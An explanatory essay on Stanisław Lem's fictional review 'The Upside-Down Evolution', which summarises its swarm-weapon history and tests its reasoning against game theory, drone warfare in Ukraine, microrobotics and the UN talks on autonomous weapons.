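# Stanisław Lem's "The Upside-Down Evolution": miniature autonomous weapons that replace armies

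## What is "The Upside-Down Evolution", and what happens in it?

"The Upside-Down Evolution" is a short work of fiction by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, written as a review of an imaginary military history. Its full title is *Weapon Systems of the Twenty-First Century or The Upside-Down Evolution* (1983). The history covers a century in which engineers shrink weapons to the size of insects, first soldiers and then officers disappear from war, and people can no longer tell whether a hurricane is natural or an attack.

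Most foreign readers know Lem (1921–2006) through his novel *Solaris* (1961). He also wrote long nonfiction about where technology might lead, above all *Summa technologiae* (1964), which the entry *Lem, Stanisław* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats as the key to his fiction. In the early 1970s he began writing reviews of and introductions to books that did not exist, starting with the collections *A Perfect Vacuum* and *Imaginary Magnitude*. In *Apocryphs*, Lem attributed this to impatience. Turning an idea into a narrative took a lot of hard work that he considered unintellectual, and he could try more experiments by reviewing books than by writing them. "The Upside-Down Evolution" therefore has almost no plot and only one character, the reviewer.

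Lem wrote the text in Polish, but it first appeared in German. The Lem wiki Lemopedia, under *The Upside-down Evolution German Suhrkamp 1983*, lists an 84-page paperback from Suhrkamp in Edda Werfel's translation. The bookseller Schweitzer Online, under *Waffensysteme des 21. Jahrhunderts oder The Upside Down Evolution*, gives the date as 1 October 1983 and confirms that Werfel translated from Polish. The English version followed in February 1986 in *One Human Minute*, a volume of three such reviews translated by Catherine S. Leach. The Polish edition came out a few weeks later. According to Author Wars, under *Biblioteka XXI wieku*, the printers finished its 100,000 copies in March 1986. Lem had dated all three pieces in it to 1982 or 1983, so the nuclear stalemate at the start of the story was current when he wrote it, and everything from the 1990s onward was invented.

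### The narrator's secret

The narrator says that Dr. R.G. briefly lent him a three-volume history of twenty-first-century weapons, published in 2105. Dr. R.G. has since died, apparently after burning the books, and the narrator fears for his own life if anyone learns what he knows. He considers locking a written account in a bank vault, but vaults can be robbed. He decides instead to publish the truth as science fiction so that nobody will take it seriously.

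He says he has tried this once before. In *His Master's Voice*, a real novel by Lem, he planted a doctrine of wearing down an opponent economically through an arms race. Thirteen years later, he reports, the United States publicly adopted much the same doctrine, and no one noticed the match. That emboldened him to tell the rest.

This makes the text awkward to read as a forecast. The narrator hoped readers would laugh it off, and anyone who believes it is trusting a man who has just explained why he publishes in disguise. The frame is not evidence for or against the predictions, so readers can judge them only by whatever reasoning Lem supplies.

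Lem's choice of a history book probably matters more than the joke about secrecy. A historian in 2105 already knows how things turned out and can leave out what didn't happen, while a forecaster has to weigh the possibilities and give some idea of how likely they are. The tone of hindsight lets Lem present some very large leaps as settled fact, such as a microbe that grows computer circuits.

Reviewers in 1986 gave different but fitting descriptions of the piece's tone. Kirkus Reviews found it frightening and plausible. The New York Times review, which the official Lem site, Lem.pl, reprints, called it witty and occasionally hilarious.

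### From the nuclear stalemate to the synsect

The history begins after Hiroshima. The two superpowers deter each other with the threat of mutual destruction and keep building up their arsenals. They add bigger warheads, which Lem's narrator calls the hammer, and get better at detecting and shooting down the other side's missiles, which he calls the scalpel. The systems grow so complicated and fast that chance would decide any real battle, and new designs become obsolete before factories can produce them. Early in the twenty-first century, physicists look for a way to disable nuclear warheads from a distance, but find that it would take far more energy than all the warheads contain. People expect either world peace or the end of the world, but neither happens.

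In Lem's fictional 1990s, armies acquire "Fire & Forget" missiles, which find their own targets after launch. These already come close to what people now call autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Machines also replace human spies, at first under water, where mines track ships passing overhead, distinguish warships from merchant ships and send coded reports. Meanwhile, young men in rich countries now find the idea of dying for one's country ridiculous, and the price of a single aircraft is approaching a billion dollars.

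Then computing becomes almost free. Genetic engineers breed a bacterium, named after Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that produces circuits smaller than a fly's eggs. People call these circuits "grain", and after four years of mass production a handful costs no more than a handful of corn. The historians of 2105 mark this as the start of what Lem calls unhumanization, the removal of people from war, first from the fighting, then from command and weapons design.

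At first the generals only fit grain into smaller, unmanned versions of the tanks and guns they already have, much as the first car makers put an engine in a cart and took off the harness. The major change comes towards the middle of the century, when engineers stop trying to copy the human brain and copy the nervous systems of insects instead. The narrator calls the result artificial instinct, meaning programmed, insect-like behaviour without general intelligence, which according to Lem is all that most soldiering requires.

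The result is the synsect, or "synthetic insect", a tiny non-living weapon with built-in behaviour and about as much brain as an ant. Lem lists ceramic crustaceans, titanium worms and flying imitations of wasps and bees. Each flier is aircraft, pilot and missile in one. Many synsects can bury themselves before a nuclear strike and crawl out afterwards to carry on. Others make fog or rain to suit a campaign.

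The narrator warns that "locusts" and "wasps" are rough approximations, much as a modern visitor might describe the cars on a city street to Columbus's contemporaries as carriages without horses. Anyone comparing the story with real machines should probably remember this.

The old weapons do not last long against the new ones. Synsects (synthetic insects) get into gun barrels and engines and wreck them. A soldier facing them, however brave, is like a doctor fighting cholera with a revolver. An army can still burn land to glass with hydrogen bombs, but an hour later a "military rain" falls there and new troops form from the drops. Front lines disappear, and people leave the battlefield because they would die there in seconds.

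### How a microarmy fights

Synsects fight as a microarmy, a mass that is effective only as a whole, just as a bee colony can survive but a lone bee can't. Lem describes two kinds of microarmy, which he says work on opposite principles.

Armies of the first kind are autonomous and advance like a column of ants or a cloud of locusts. Everything they need to do is programmed in beforehand, so they don't need a link to headquarters. This suits a battlefield where nuclear explosions keep cutting communications. Autonomy also makes the cloud hard to destroy, since a bomb only opens a hole that more of the cloud then fills.

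The second principle is telotropism. (In biology, a tropism is an organism's automatic turning or growth towards a stimulus.) A telotropic army sets out as scattered particles that approach from many directions and join into a working machine only when they reach the objective, so until then the enemy has no weapon to shoot at. Lem's simplest example is a nuclear warhead that travels as something like fog or dust and assembles on arrival. He doesn't explain how the pieces find one another, and the idea works better as an image of an attack without a visible attacker than as engineering.

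These armies have no uniforms and no front, so they need a way to tell friend from foe, which the narrator calls the greatest problem of the period. Twentieth-century forces used passwords, radioing a challenge to an aircraft and attacking it if it gave the wrong answer. That no longer works, so the designers again copy living things, borrowing from the immune system, whose antibodies bind to foreign material, and from camouflage and mimicry, so that a weapon can pass for pollen, gnats or drops of water.

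Lem borrows from both antibodies, which recognise intruders, and mimicry, which helps intruders avoid recognition. He combines the two without explaining how a synsect identifies its own side, though he clearly means that the designers found a way. The New York Times reviewer went further than the text in reporting that synsects made friend and foe impossible to tell apart. In the story, people can no longer tell what is attacking them, or whether they are being attacked at all.

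### Why the evolution is upside down

Experts in the story use the title phrase to describe the development of weapons, which begin large, with missiles and aircraft carriers, and end up microscopic. Life on Earth evolved in the opposite direction. It began with microscopic organisms, and over the ages some of their descendants became very large.

The reversal applies to the individual soldier, not the army. Soldiers get smaller and simpler until they have the brain of a termite, but Lem compares a microarmy to an ecosystem, with rivalries and partnerships among many kinds of synsect, and says that a whole university senate would lack the wisdom even to inspect one. That is roughly why the army can no longer have officers. Engineers also lose their role after the first microarmies, because non-living "microdesigners" draft later generations of soldiers, test them in combat and send them on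 for mass production.

### A war nobody can see

Once humans no longer take part in the fighting, acts of war become hard to distinguish from pollution or natural disasters. Corrosive rain eats through roads and factory roofs, and investigators cannot determine whether pollution or sabotage caused it. Cattle die of a disease that may or may not be natural. A hurricane wrecks a coast, and a swarm too small to see may have steered it there. Police cannot question a captured synsect as they once could a human saboteur.

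In present-day security policy terms, this is a failure of attribution, the task of establishing who caused a harmful event, or whether anyone did. Lem shows that more evidence doesn't help, because the same facts support opposite conclusions equally well. The disasters strike every country, so some people conclude that they must be natural, and others that every country must be secretly attacking every other.

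Governments learn to exploit the confusion. A government can stage a disaster on its own soil and make it look so obviously artificial that the public blames the enemy. A rich country sells poor ones cheap flour and grain laced with a drug that lowers sexual potency. Military academies offer a course in "cryptocryptics", the secret teaching of how to covertly use weapons that pass for acts of nature.

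By now, the narrator says, war is peace and peace is war. George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* made the slogan famous as a dictatorship's lie, but Lem's narrator means that it has become true. Technology has made natural and artificial things indistinguishable, so people can no longer tell a misfortune from an attack.

Disarmament talks make no progress because new weapons arrive faster than diplomats can agree about the old ones. At the end of the century, this forces the great powers into a new type of agreement. The narrator declines to describe it because it belongs to the twenty-second century, and hints only that it frees the Earth from one technological trap and puts it in another.

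### The Invincible and Peace on Earth

Lem had imagined a machine swarm twenty years earlier, in his novel *The Invincible* (1964). A spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to look for a lost sister ship, and its crew find clouds of tiny metal "flies" descended from machines that another civilisation left there millions of years before. A single fly is harmless, but a cloud of them can generate an electromagnetic field strong enough to wipe a person's memory, which is what happened to the missing crew.

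In *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, her foreword to the 2020 edition, N. Katherine Hayles explains that small machines won out on Regis III because they lived on sunlight and a smaller machine needs less of it. She also explains how such simple units could act together, which Lem leaves vague in both works. In computer simulations of flocks and shoals, each animal responds only to the four or five nearest to it, and a few lines of code produce complex group behaviour.

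The big difference between the two stories is where the swarm comes from. Nobody designed the flies in *The Invincible*. Lem.pl describes them as a "spontaneously created population", and the crew's best course in the end is to leave the planet alone. In "The Upside-Down Evolution", people build the swarm on purpose, on their own planet, so they can't leave.

Lem soon reused the material in *Peace on Earth*, a novel he finished in 1984 and first published in Swedish translation the next year. In it, his recurring hero, the space traveller Ijon Tichy, receives a heavy book in the mail about the unhumanization of weapons, this time by a single author, Meslant. Tichy's summary of the book condenses the 1983 review, often nearly word for word.

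The figures differ between the review and the novel, though, so Lem evidently didn't mean readers to rely on them. A Second World War aircraft costs as much as thirty cars in the review and twenty in the novel. The meteorite that killed off the dinosaurs fell 65 million years ago in the review and 70 million in the novel.

In the novel, the mysterious agreement is a treaty that Meslant calls the Geneva Agreement. Under it, the powers ship all their weapons to the Moon, where each country gets a zone and machines carry on the arms race without people. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *Peace on Earth*, called the arrangement a kind of super-detente. After contact with the Moon breaks off, governments start to worry that the machines are planning an invasion, so they send Tichy to look.

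In *Peace on Earth*, a laser on the Moon cuts the connection between the two halves of Ijon Tichy's brain, and he comes home unable to reach half of what he knows. Culture.pl points out that this is presumably what keeps him alive, since his employers and their enemies all want the information and none of them can get it. He has also unknowingly brought back some lunar dust, which is what the weapons on the Moon have evolved into. The dust then destroys the Earth's stored information and the machinery that depends on it.

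## Why do the weapons become small, cheap and mindless, and is the reasoning sound?

Lem gives four reasons why armies replace missiles and tanks with synsects: very complex systems break down, large weapons become unaffordable, small creatures survive disasters that kill big ones, and most soldiering takes no intelligence. These are also claims about the real world, and four decades of evidence support the case for cheap weapons in large numbers much more strongly than the case for making them as small as insects or for doing without intelligence.

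### Complex systems break down

To show why nobody in the story can rely on the nuclear arsenals, Lem imagines a system with a million parts, each of which fails one time in a million, and says it is certain to break down.

A breakdown is likely but not certain. If the parts fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in a run is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Lem seems to have mistaken an average for a certainty. The system averages one failure per run, but some runs have two or three and more than a third have none. Over five runs the chance of at least one failure rises above 99%, so the error hardly matters for a machine in daily use. It matters more for an all-out nuclear exchange, which would presumably happen only once.

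The sum also holds only if one failed part stops the whole system, and engineers add spare parts to prevent that. Lem knows this and mentions the parallel computers on the American space shuttle, but he objects that the method becomes unwieldy. A ship bound for a distant planet might need fifty computers, which would have to vote on what to do. He prefers the way living bodies cope, with spare organs, self-repair and control shared among several centres. His argument about testing is stronger, because engineers find a system's weak points by running it and nobody can hold a trial run of a nuclear war.

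An army can tolerate failures much more easily if it uses many small machines instead of one big one. Suppose it sends 1,000 units and each has a 50% chance of being lost on the way. On average 500 arrive, and the chance that fewer than 400 arrive is about one in ten billion. A commander who needs 400 can therefore count on getting them, even though about half the units will probably be lost.

That holds only if the losses are independent. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance of a software fault or a jamming signal that stops every unit at once. The chance of getting 400 through drops to about 90%, and sending a million units instead of a thousand won't raise it. The shuttle's designers had the same problem. Its four main computers ran identical programs, so one coding mistake could have stopped all four. NASA therefore added a fifth computer with separately written software.

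Shared weaknesses have been very common among drones in Ukraine. *Game of drones* (2025), from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, cites an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75% of the drones both sides used in 2024. Most of those drones needed a radio link to an operator, and one jammer can cut many links. Both armies have since turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Ukraine's forces received 374,000 of them in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. But about 90% of the available fibre comes from China, so these drones share a new weakness, their dependence on one country.

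Lem's autonomous synsects need no radio link, so jamming would not stop them, but every copy would share any mistake in the program. Lem describes a similar weakness in *Peace on Earth*, where a defender can make a drifting cloud of nuclear particles clump together and reach critical mass too early.

Variety gives these weapons some protection. Lem's microarmies contain many kinds of synsect, and Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models. OSW considers the variety of drones mostly a drawback, because their quality and operating methods differ so much, but it probably also makes them harder to defeat with a single countermeasure.

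### Two cost curves

Lem's economic argument starts with the price of aircraft. A First World War plane cost about as much as a good car. By the end of the century a stealth bomber costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if prices keep rising at that rate, each superpower will be able to afford only 20 to 25 new planes over the next eighty years. Unhumanization, the replacement of soldiers by autonomous weapons, begins when the rising price of aircraft crosses the falling price of computing.

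Norman Augustine, an American aerospace executive and former defence official, had published much the same rising curve in 1979. Using Augustine's charts, Johnstone calculates in *Augustine’s Law* (2022) that the price of a combat aircraft was rising about 15% a year, quadrupling every decade, while the defence budget grew 2.5% a year. If both trends continued, the entire US defence budget for 2054 would buy one aircraft.

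Augustine's trend did not continue. If it had, a fighter would have cost $6.24 billion in 2019, but Johnstone puts the actual figure at $146 million. Since 1980 the price has risen by only about 4% a year. Johnstone works for Lockheed, which makes fighters and has an interest in the answer, but no known fighter costs $6 billion.

*Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is more pessimistic. It cites an official estimate of $300 million for the next crewed American fighter, and notes that the Pentagon planned to buy 72% fewer fighters in 2025 than it had bought in 1985. The two accounts are compatible, because prices have risen faster than inflation and orders have shrunk, but far more slowly than Augustine's curve implied.

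Lem's forecast closely fits one aircraft, the B-2 stealth bomber. The United States planned 132 and built 21, according to the Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* (2024). For air forces as a whole, he was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* counts about 3,300 American fighters in 2025 and projects 3,600 in 2040. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) reports 191 F-35 deliveries in a year, to all customers. At that pace, Lem's supply for eighty years would take about seven weeks to deliver.

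Mass production is a large part of the reason. According to Air Data News, the standard F-35A cost more than $250 million in the first production lot and $77.9 million by the fourteenth. Breaking Defense's *F-35 costs jump in latest production lots* reports that the price has since risen to $92 million in the latest lots.

Lem did far better with the falling curve. The typical small attack drone in Ukraine is an FPV ("first-person view") drone, which an operator steers through a headset showing live video from its camera. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* puts its price at $300 to $400. Ukraine made a few thousand in 2022, and its forces were due to receive 3 million during 2025 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

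| Weapon | Price of one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| F-35A fighter | $92 million | Breaking Defense |
| Planned US drone to fly alongside fighters | $25–30 million (estimate) | CSIS |
| Patriot interceptor missile | over $3 million | Just Security |
| Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone | about $2,500 | Just Security |
| Ukrainian FPV attack drone | $300–400 | Just Security |

One F-35A costs as much as 230,000 FPV drones at $400 each. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reports a battlefield case in which the target cost more than 47,000 times as much as the drone that destroyed it.

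Such comparisons somewhat understate the cost of a drone strike. OSW cites an estimate that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, so a success takes between two and a half and five drones on average. That is still only $1,000 to $2,000 in drones. Total spending is still high, because armies respond to low prices by buying in bulk. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* covers just the first half of 2026, and the sum, roughly $8 billion, is twice that of a year earlier.

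Cheap drones also haven't replaced expensive weapons the way the synsects do in the story. Ukraine still wants aircraft, artillery and tanks. Olchowski explains in *Drony nie wygrywają wojen* ("Drones don't win wars") that drones cannot break through a front line, control airspace or stand in for infantry.

Removing the pilot doesn't guarantee a low price either. The American drone in the table grew out of a project that aimed for $3 million per aircraft, and CSIS warns that the tenfold rise looks like the Pentagon's old habit of chasing performance. Lem treats rising prices as something that just happens to big weapons, but CSIS notes that the car and microchip industries made their products much better with almost no rise in cost. Rising weapon prices therefore probably have more to do with how governments buy weapons than with the weapons' size.

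### The dinosaurs and the insects

Cost alone can't explain why Lem's weapons become as small as insects, so he also draws on the extinction of the dinosaurs. In his account, a meteorite ten kilometres wide threw up so much dust that plants could not photosynthesise for at least four months. The large plant-eaters starved, followed by the animals that ate them, but at least 700,000 of the roughly 750,000 insect species survived. Lem concludes that the more destructive a force is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it, and he applies this to soldiers under nuclear attack.

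Later evidence supports the meteorite impact Lem described. He had to explain why nobody had found a crater, but geologists identified it in Mexico in 1991. Lem's insect numbers are much too exact, since only a tiny share of insect species left fossils. Insects may also have suffered more than he thought. In 2002 the palaeontologist Conrad Labandeira and colleagues reported that specialised kinds of insect damage became much rarer on fossil leaves in North Dakota after the impact.

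More seriously, Lem's rule doesn't follow from his own account. His dinosaurs die of hunger, and big animals go hungry first because they need so much food. A tank doesn't eat, so it could be stored through four months of darkness. Nuclear weapons kill with heat, blast and radiation, and small size gives little protection against heat, since small objects warm up faster than large ones. Insects do tolerate radiation unusually well, as Lem mentions, but that tolerance comes from their living cells, so it doesn't carry over to insect-sized machines.

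The value of spreading out and digging in does carry over. A bomb destroys only what is within its reach, and soil blocks much of the heat and radiation. Lem's synsects do both, but machines the size of a shoebox could too.

Lem had a better argument for smallness in *The Invincible*, whose solar-powered flies need very little energy. But the synsects' energy supply also looks like their least plausible feature. In *Peace on Earth (1987)*, a 2022 Robohub review of Lem's later novel, the roboticist Robin Murphy calls the novel's swarms thought-provoking but complains that Lem "hand waves over limiting factors such as power and communication".

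Lem partly answers the objection about communication, since his autonomous armies work without a link to headquarters. He offers almost no answer on power, and recent work on very small robots suggests that Murphy was right to object on that point.

In January 2025 Kevin Chen's group at MIT reported a flying robot that weighs less than a gram and can hover for about 17 minutes, far longer than any earlier robot of its size, but it draws its electricity through a wire. Later that year the group reported a hopping robot of similar weight that used about 60% less energy than a flying one and could carry roughly ten times the load, but it also needed a wire. Engineers at Berkeley built a 21-milligram flier less than a centimetre across that works without a wire, but it flies only inside a magnetic field generated by external equipment.

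The swimming robots that teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented in December 2025 are smaller still. They measure about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, carry their own computer, sensors and solar cells, and cost about a penny each. They can run for months on light, and they signal temperature readings by wiggling, which their makers compare to the dance of honeybees. But they have only about 75 billionths of a watt of power, work only in liquid, and swim at most about one body length per second, so travelling a kilometre would take more than a month.

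A machine the size of a speck of dust can therefore be cheap, compute and last a long time, but it cannot yet do so while also flying, travelling far or carrying a useful load. Weapons that need any of those abilities are still far bigger. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a drone that reportedly hit a target 110 kilometres away. That drone is much larger than a wasp. A smaller battery holds less energy and a smaller warhead holds less explosive, and even free computing would not remove those limits.

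### Is instinct enough?

A tiny weapon has room for only a tiny brain, and Lem argues that this is no handicap. His fictional experts of 2040 conclude that people in 97.8% of jobs, in offices as well as factories, do not need intelligence for most of what they do. They need a grasp of the situation, skill, care and enterprise, and insects have all of these. The figure has no source and the decimal point is presumably a joke, but Lem develops the claim in some detail.

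Lem's example is a digger wasp. She stings a cricket so that it is paralysed but alive, digs a burrow, and leaves the cricket outside while she checks the burrow for damp and ants. Then she drags the cricket in, lays an egg on it and flies off to start again. Lem suggests that she may have enough nerve tissue to drive a truck to a distant city, and that evolution merely programmed it for something else. Intelligence can even be a drawback in a soldier, since it comes with a strong wish to stay alive, whereas a bee will sting to defend the hive even though stinging kills it.

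Lem leaves out the best-known fact about this wasp. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside inspecting. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and Fabre could make her repeat this dozens of times. Not every wasp he tried was so easily fooled. Wasps rarely face this kind of interference, but the same weakness matters a great deal in war, where an enemy is always looking for habits to exploit.

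Lem's preference for insects went beyond this story. Prisco, in *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, quotes a 1964 remark by Lem on our tendency "to overestimate the role of intelligence as a value in itself". From the mid-1980s, within a few years of the review, the leading roboticist Rodney Brooks of MIT built machines along these lines, with no central plan or internal map. Simple layers of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering about, linked sensors directly to motors. His six-legged robot Genghis could scramble over rough ground this way. Like Lem, Brooks and Anita Flynn combined instinct with large numbers in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (1989), which proposed exploring planets with swarms of small robots, partly because a mission with many robots can continue after losing some.

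Brooks, however, drew nearly the opposite lesson from evolution. Lem's narrator says that instinct appeared almost a billion years before intelligence, and takes this as clear proof that instinct is easier to produce. Brooks argued that perception and movement must be the hard part because their development took up most of evolutionary history, and that reasoning and language were fairly simple once they were in place. Robotics research has mostly supported his claim about perception and movement. Computers played good chess long before a robot could cross a cluttered room. Lem may well be right that an insect's abilities are enough for many jobs, but those abilities are not easy to build.

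The philosopher Robin Zebrowski defends Lem on different grounds. In *Artificial instinct* (2021), she argues that AI researchers set out to copy the human mind without asking whether it was a good model, and that a machine built to be human-like will have human flaws. She connects Lem's artificial instinct with the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on gut feelings, the bodily shortcuts that people build up on top of older, inborn systems. One of Damasio's patients, who had lost these shortcuts through brain damage, spent nearly half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment, so reasoning alone may not be enough even for a simple choice like this.

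Zebrowski also thought Lem's joke about computer scientists who taught machines "to carry on stupid conversations with not-too-bright people" was still apt. She doubted that training on language alone could produce general intelligence, and pointed to the biases of the language model GPT-3. She said no machine had yet passed the Turing test, in which it must pass for a person in conversation.

This part of the case has aged badly. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a Turing test in which judges chatted with a person and a program at once. When the program was the language model GPT-4.5, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Models that began as conversational programs now also write software and do advanced mathematics. The biases Zebrowski described were real, and a language model is hardly a copy of a human mind, so her doubts about human-likeness as a goal still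 have some force. But the pursuit of general ability through language has been very productive, which counts against Lem's experts, who call their predecessors blind for pursuing artificial intelligence before artificial instinct.

Small drones fit Lem's argument better. To get past jamming, Ukrainian engineers have given some of them software that recognises a target in the camera image and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres. This doesn't require the intelligence to hold a conversation, so it is close to artificial instinct. Amir's example shows that the software now fits in a drone that costs about $500. But in late 2025 OSW reported that poor video often spoiled the recognition, and that the software could not reliably aim for a tank's weak spot.

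Image recognition of this sort grew out of neural networks that learn from examples, not out of studying wasps. The same broad family of methods produced large language models. Progress on either instinct or intelligence has often helped the other, although Lem treats them as rival projects, one of them a mistake.

The drones also depend on a lot of intelligence that they don't carry. According to Just Security, Ukrainian engineers work alongside combat units and return modified drones to the front within weeks, because a technique that works today may be useless next month. Some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before flying them. Lem's synsects also need continual redesign, which is why his story eventually requires microdesigners. Each synsect can be mindless, provided that something much more intelligent works out what the next one should do.

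## Why can nobody in the story stop the race or stay in command?

Lem's narrator blames the arms race on a growing fear that someone else will be first to find the technology that gives "the ultimate advantage". Everyone follows the rule "If we don't do it, they will" and puts everything into new weapons. The narrator doesn't blame governments, generals or arms companies for this.

### Fear as a game

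Economists have studied whether fear alone can start an arms race. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a game in which two countries decide at the same time whether to arm. Suppose that arming takes 4 points from a country's payoff, being unarmed when the rival arms takes 10, and being the only one armed adds 1. One country's payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

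| | Rival arms | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −4 | −3 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each government is better off arming if its rival arms and holding back if its rival holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and two governments that trusted each other would have no reason to race.

An arms race can start when neither government knows how reluctant the other is to arm. Suppose a government's reluctance could be anything from 0 to 9, and only that government knows the figure. A government below 1 will arm whatever happens, because the advantage of being the only one armed outweighs its reluctance. Only one government in nine is below 1, but the risk of facing one is enough to make governments between 1 and 2 arm as well. That raises the risk for everyone else, so governments up to 3 arm, then those up to 4, and so on to the top of the range. Everyone ends up armed, although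 eight governments in nine would have preferred that nobody was.

So Lem is right that fear can be enough to drive an arms race, but "the ultimate advantage" sounds more like greed. If being the only one armed were worth 6 instead of 1, a country that loses 4 by arming would gain 2 by arming alone, and would do better to arm whether or not its rival did. That is a prisoner's dilemma, where talking doesn't help as it can in a stag hunt.

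*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how talks could help even when nobody can enforce a promise. Each government first calls itself a hawk or a dove. Governments between the peaceful ones and the outright aggressors care most about matching what the rival does, and they do best by saying "hawk", because they then know for certain what will follow. If they too said "dove" to keep the other side unarmed, everyone would say it and the word would mean nothing. If both say "hawk", both hold back, since an outright aggressor would have posed as a dove. If only one says it, both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones hold back and accept a small risk that the other is lying. When aggressors are rare enough, the chance of an arms race drops from certainty to almost zero. One aggressor in nine, as in the example above, is too many for this to work.

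Attempts to limit arms races have had mixed results. Baliga and Sjöström describe how Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, which Germany turned down. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, but Hitler had no intention of keeping to the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere in agreeing to the 1963 test ban.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries can have reason to keep a truce if the game repeats. If each country would answer a breach by arming permanently, a country that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 4 in every round after that. Keeping the truce is then the better choice for any government that cares about the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if there are later rounds and the other side notices the breach. Neither condition holds in Lem's story, because an ultimate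 advantage could settle everything in one round and inspectors can't count weapons that look like pollen.

Inspectors would already have trouble with real autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, note that an autonomous weapon and a remote-controlled one may look identical from outside. The difference may be one checkbox in the software, which the owner could change back minutes after an inspection. They suggest fitting weapons with a "glass box", a tamper-proof recorder that logs sensor data and the operator's orders. After a suspicious attack, investigators could then check whether a person had chosen the target. This seems workable for weapons a state admits to owning, but it would do little about secret ones.

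In Lem's story, when a government at a summit offers to give up a weapon, the other side also concludes that it must have a newer one. The economists' model partly supports Lem, because the worst aggressors do pose as doves. But peaceful governments also claim to be doves, so an offer to disarm doesn't prove bad intentions. The other side can learn more from an offer that would put a cheat at a disadvantage, such as one that includes inspections.

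The history of biological weapons suggests both that states can agree to stop an arms race and that they may break the agreement. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell recounts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), American scientists warned in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them unilaterally in 1969. A cynic of Lem's sort could reply that the United States still had nuclear weapons, but Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own germ-weapons programme, which the convention had no inspectors to detect.

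### Treaties that arrive too late

Lem's narrator says that mathematicians have proved disarmament impossible. He gives no mathematics, only the reasoning that a decision is out of date if the next invention arrives before negotiators reach it. It is as if the ancients had argued about banning Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, until gunpowder appeared. If negotiators need twelve years and a new weapon comes out every three, their treaty will be four generations of weapons behind.

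A treaty that bans a purpose or an effect, rather than a particular weapon, can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet. The Biological Weapons Convention covers any germ or toxin, however it was made, unless the type and quantity have a peaceful justification, so a virus that someone engineers next year is already illegal as a weapon. Another treaty, which opened for signature in 1977, forbids the hostile use of techniques that change the environment if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It would cover the steered hurricanes in Lem's story, which came out six years later. But Lem's artificial microbes aren't alive, so their makers could argue that the ban on biological agents doesn't apply to them.

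Governments have also banned weapons before armies came to depend on them. In 1995 they added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. As Altmann and Sauer note, the protocol forbids using lasers to blind people but doesn't restrict any other use of lasers. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams, and according to Issues in Science and Technology, that ban still roughly holds.

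This refutes the supposed proof, though it doesn't make disarmament easy. Lem seems to have known that the proof was weak, since the history he invented ends with the great powers reaching an agreement. Under this agreement in *Peace on Earth*, all weapons go to the Moon, including any that machines might design there later, so a new invention can't make the agreement obsolete.

### The talks in Geneva

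The UN talks on autonomous weapons are probably the closest real test of Lem's claim about slow diplomacy. They began in 2014 under the convention that contains the ban on blinding lasers. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, counted 14 countries in favour of a ban on autonomous weapons and found that none was openly arguing for the weapons, though Israel and the United States saw possible benefits. He was fairly hopeful, but warned that the laser ban was an imperfect precedent because autonomy is much more useful to an army than blinding people. Autonomy also relies on technology that civilian companies are developing anyway.

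Technology did overtake the talks. In 2017, according to Issues in Science and Technology, the Russian ambassador angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. By then, a Turkish company had already unveiled the Kargu, an attack drone about the size of a dinner plate. A UN report later described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without an operator.

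In November 2026, twelve years after the talks began, the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

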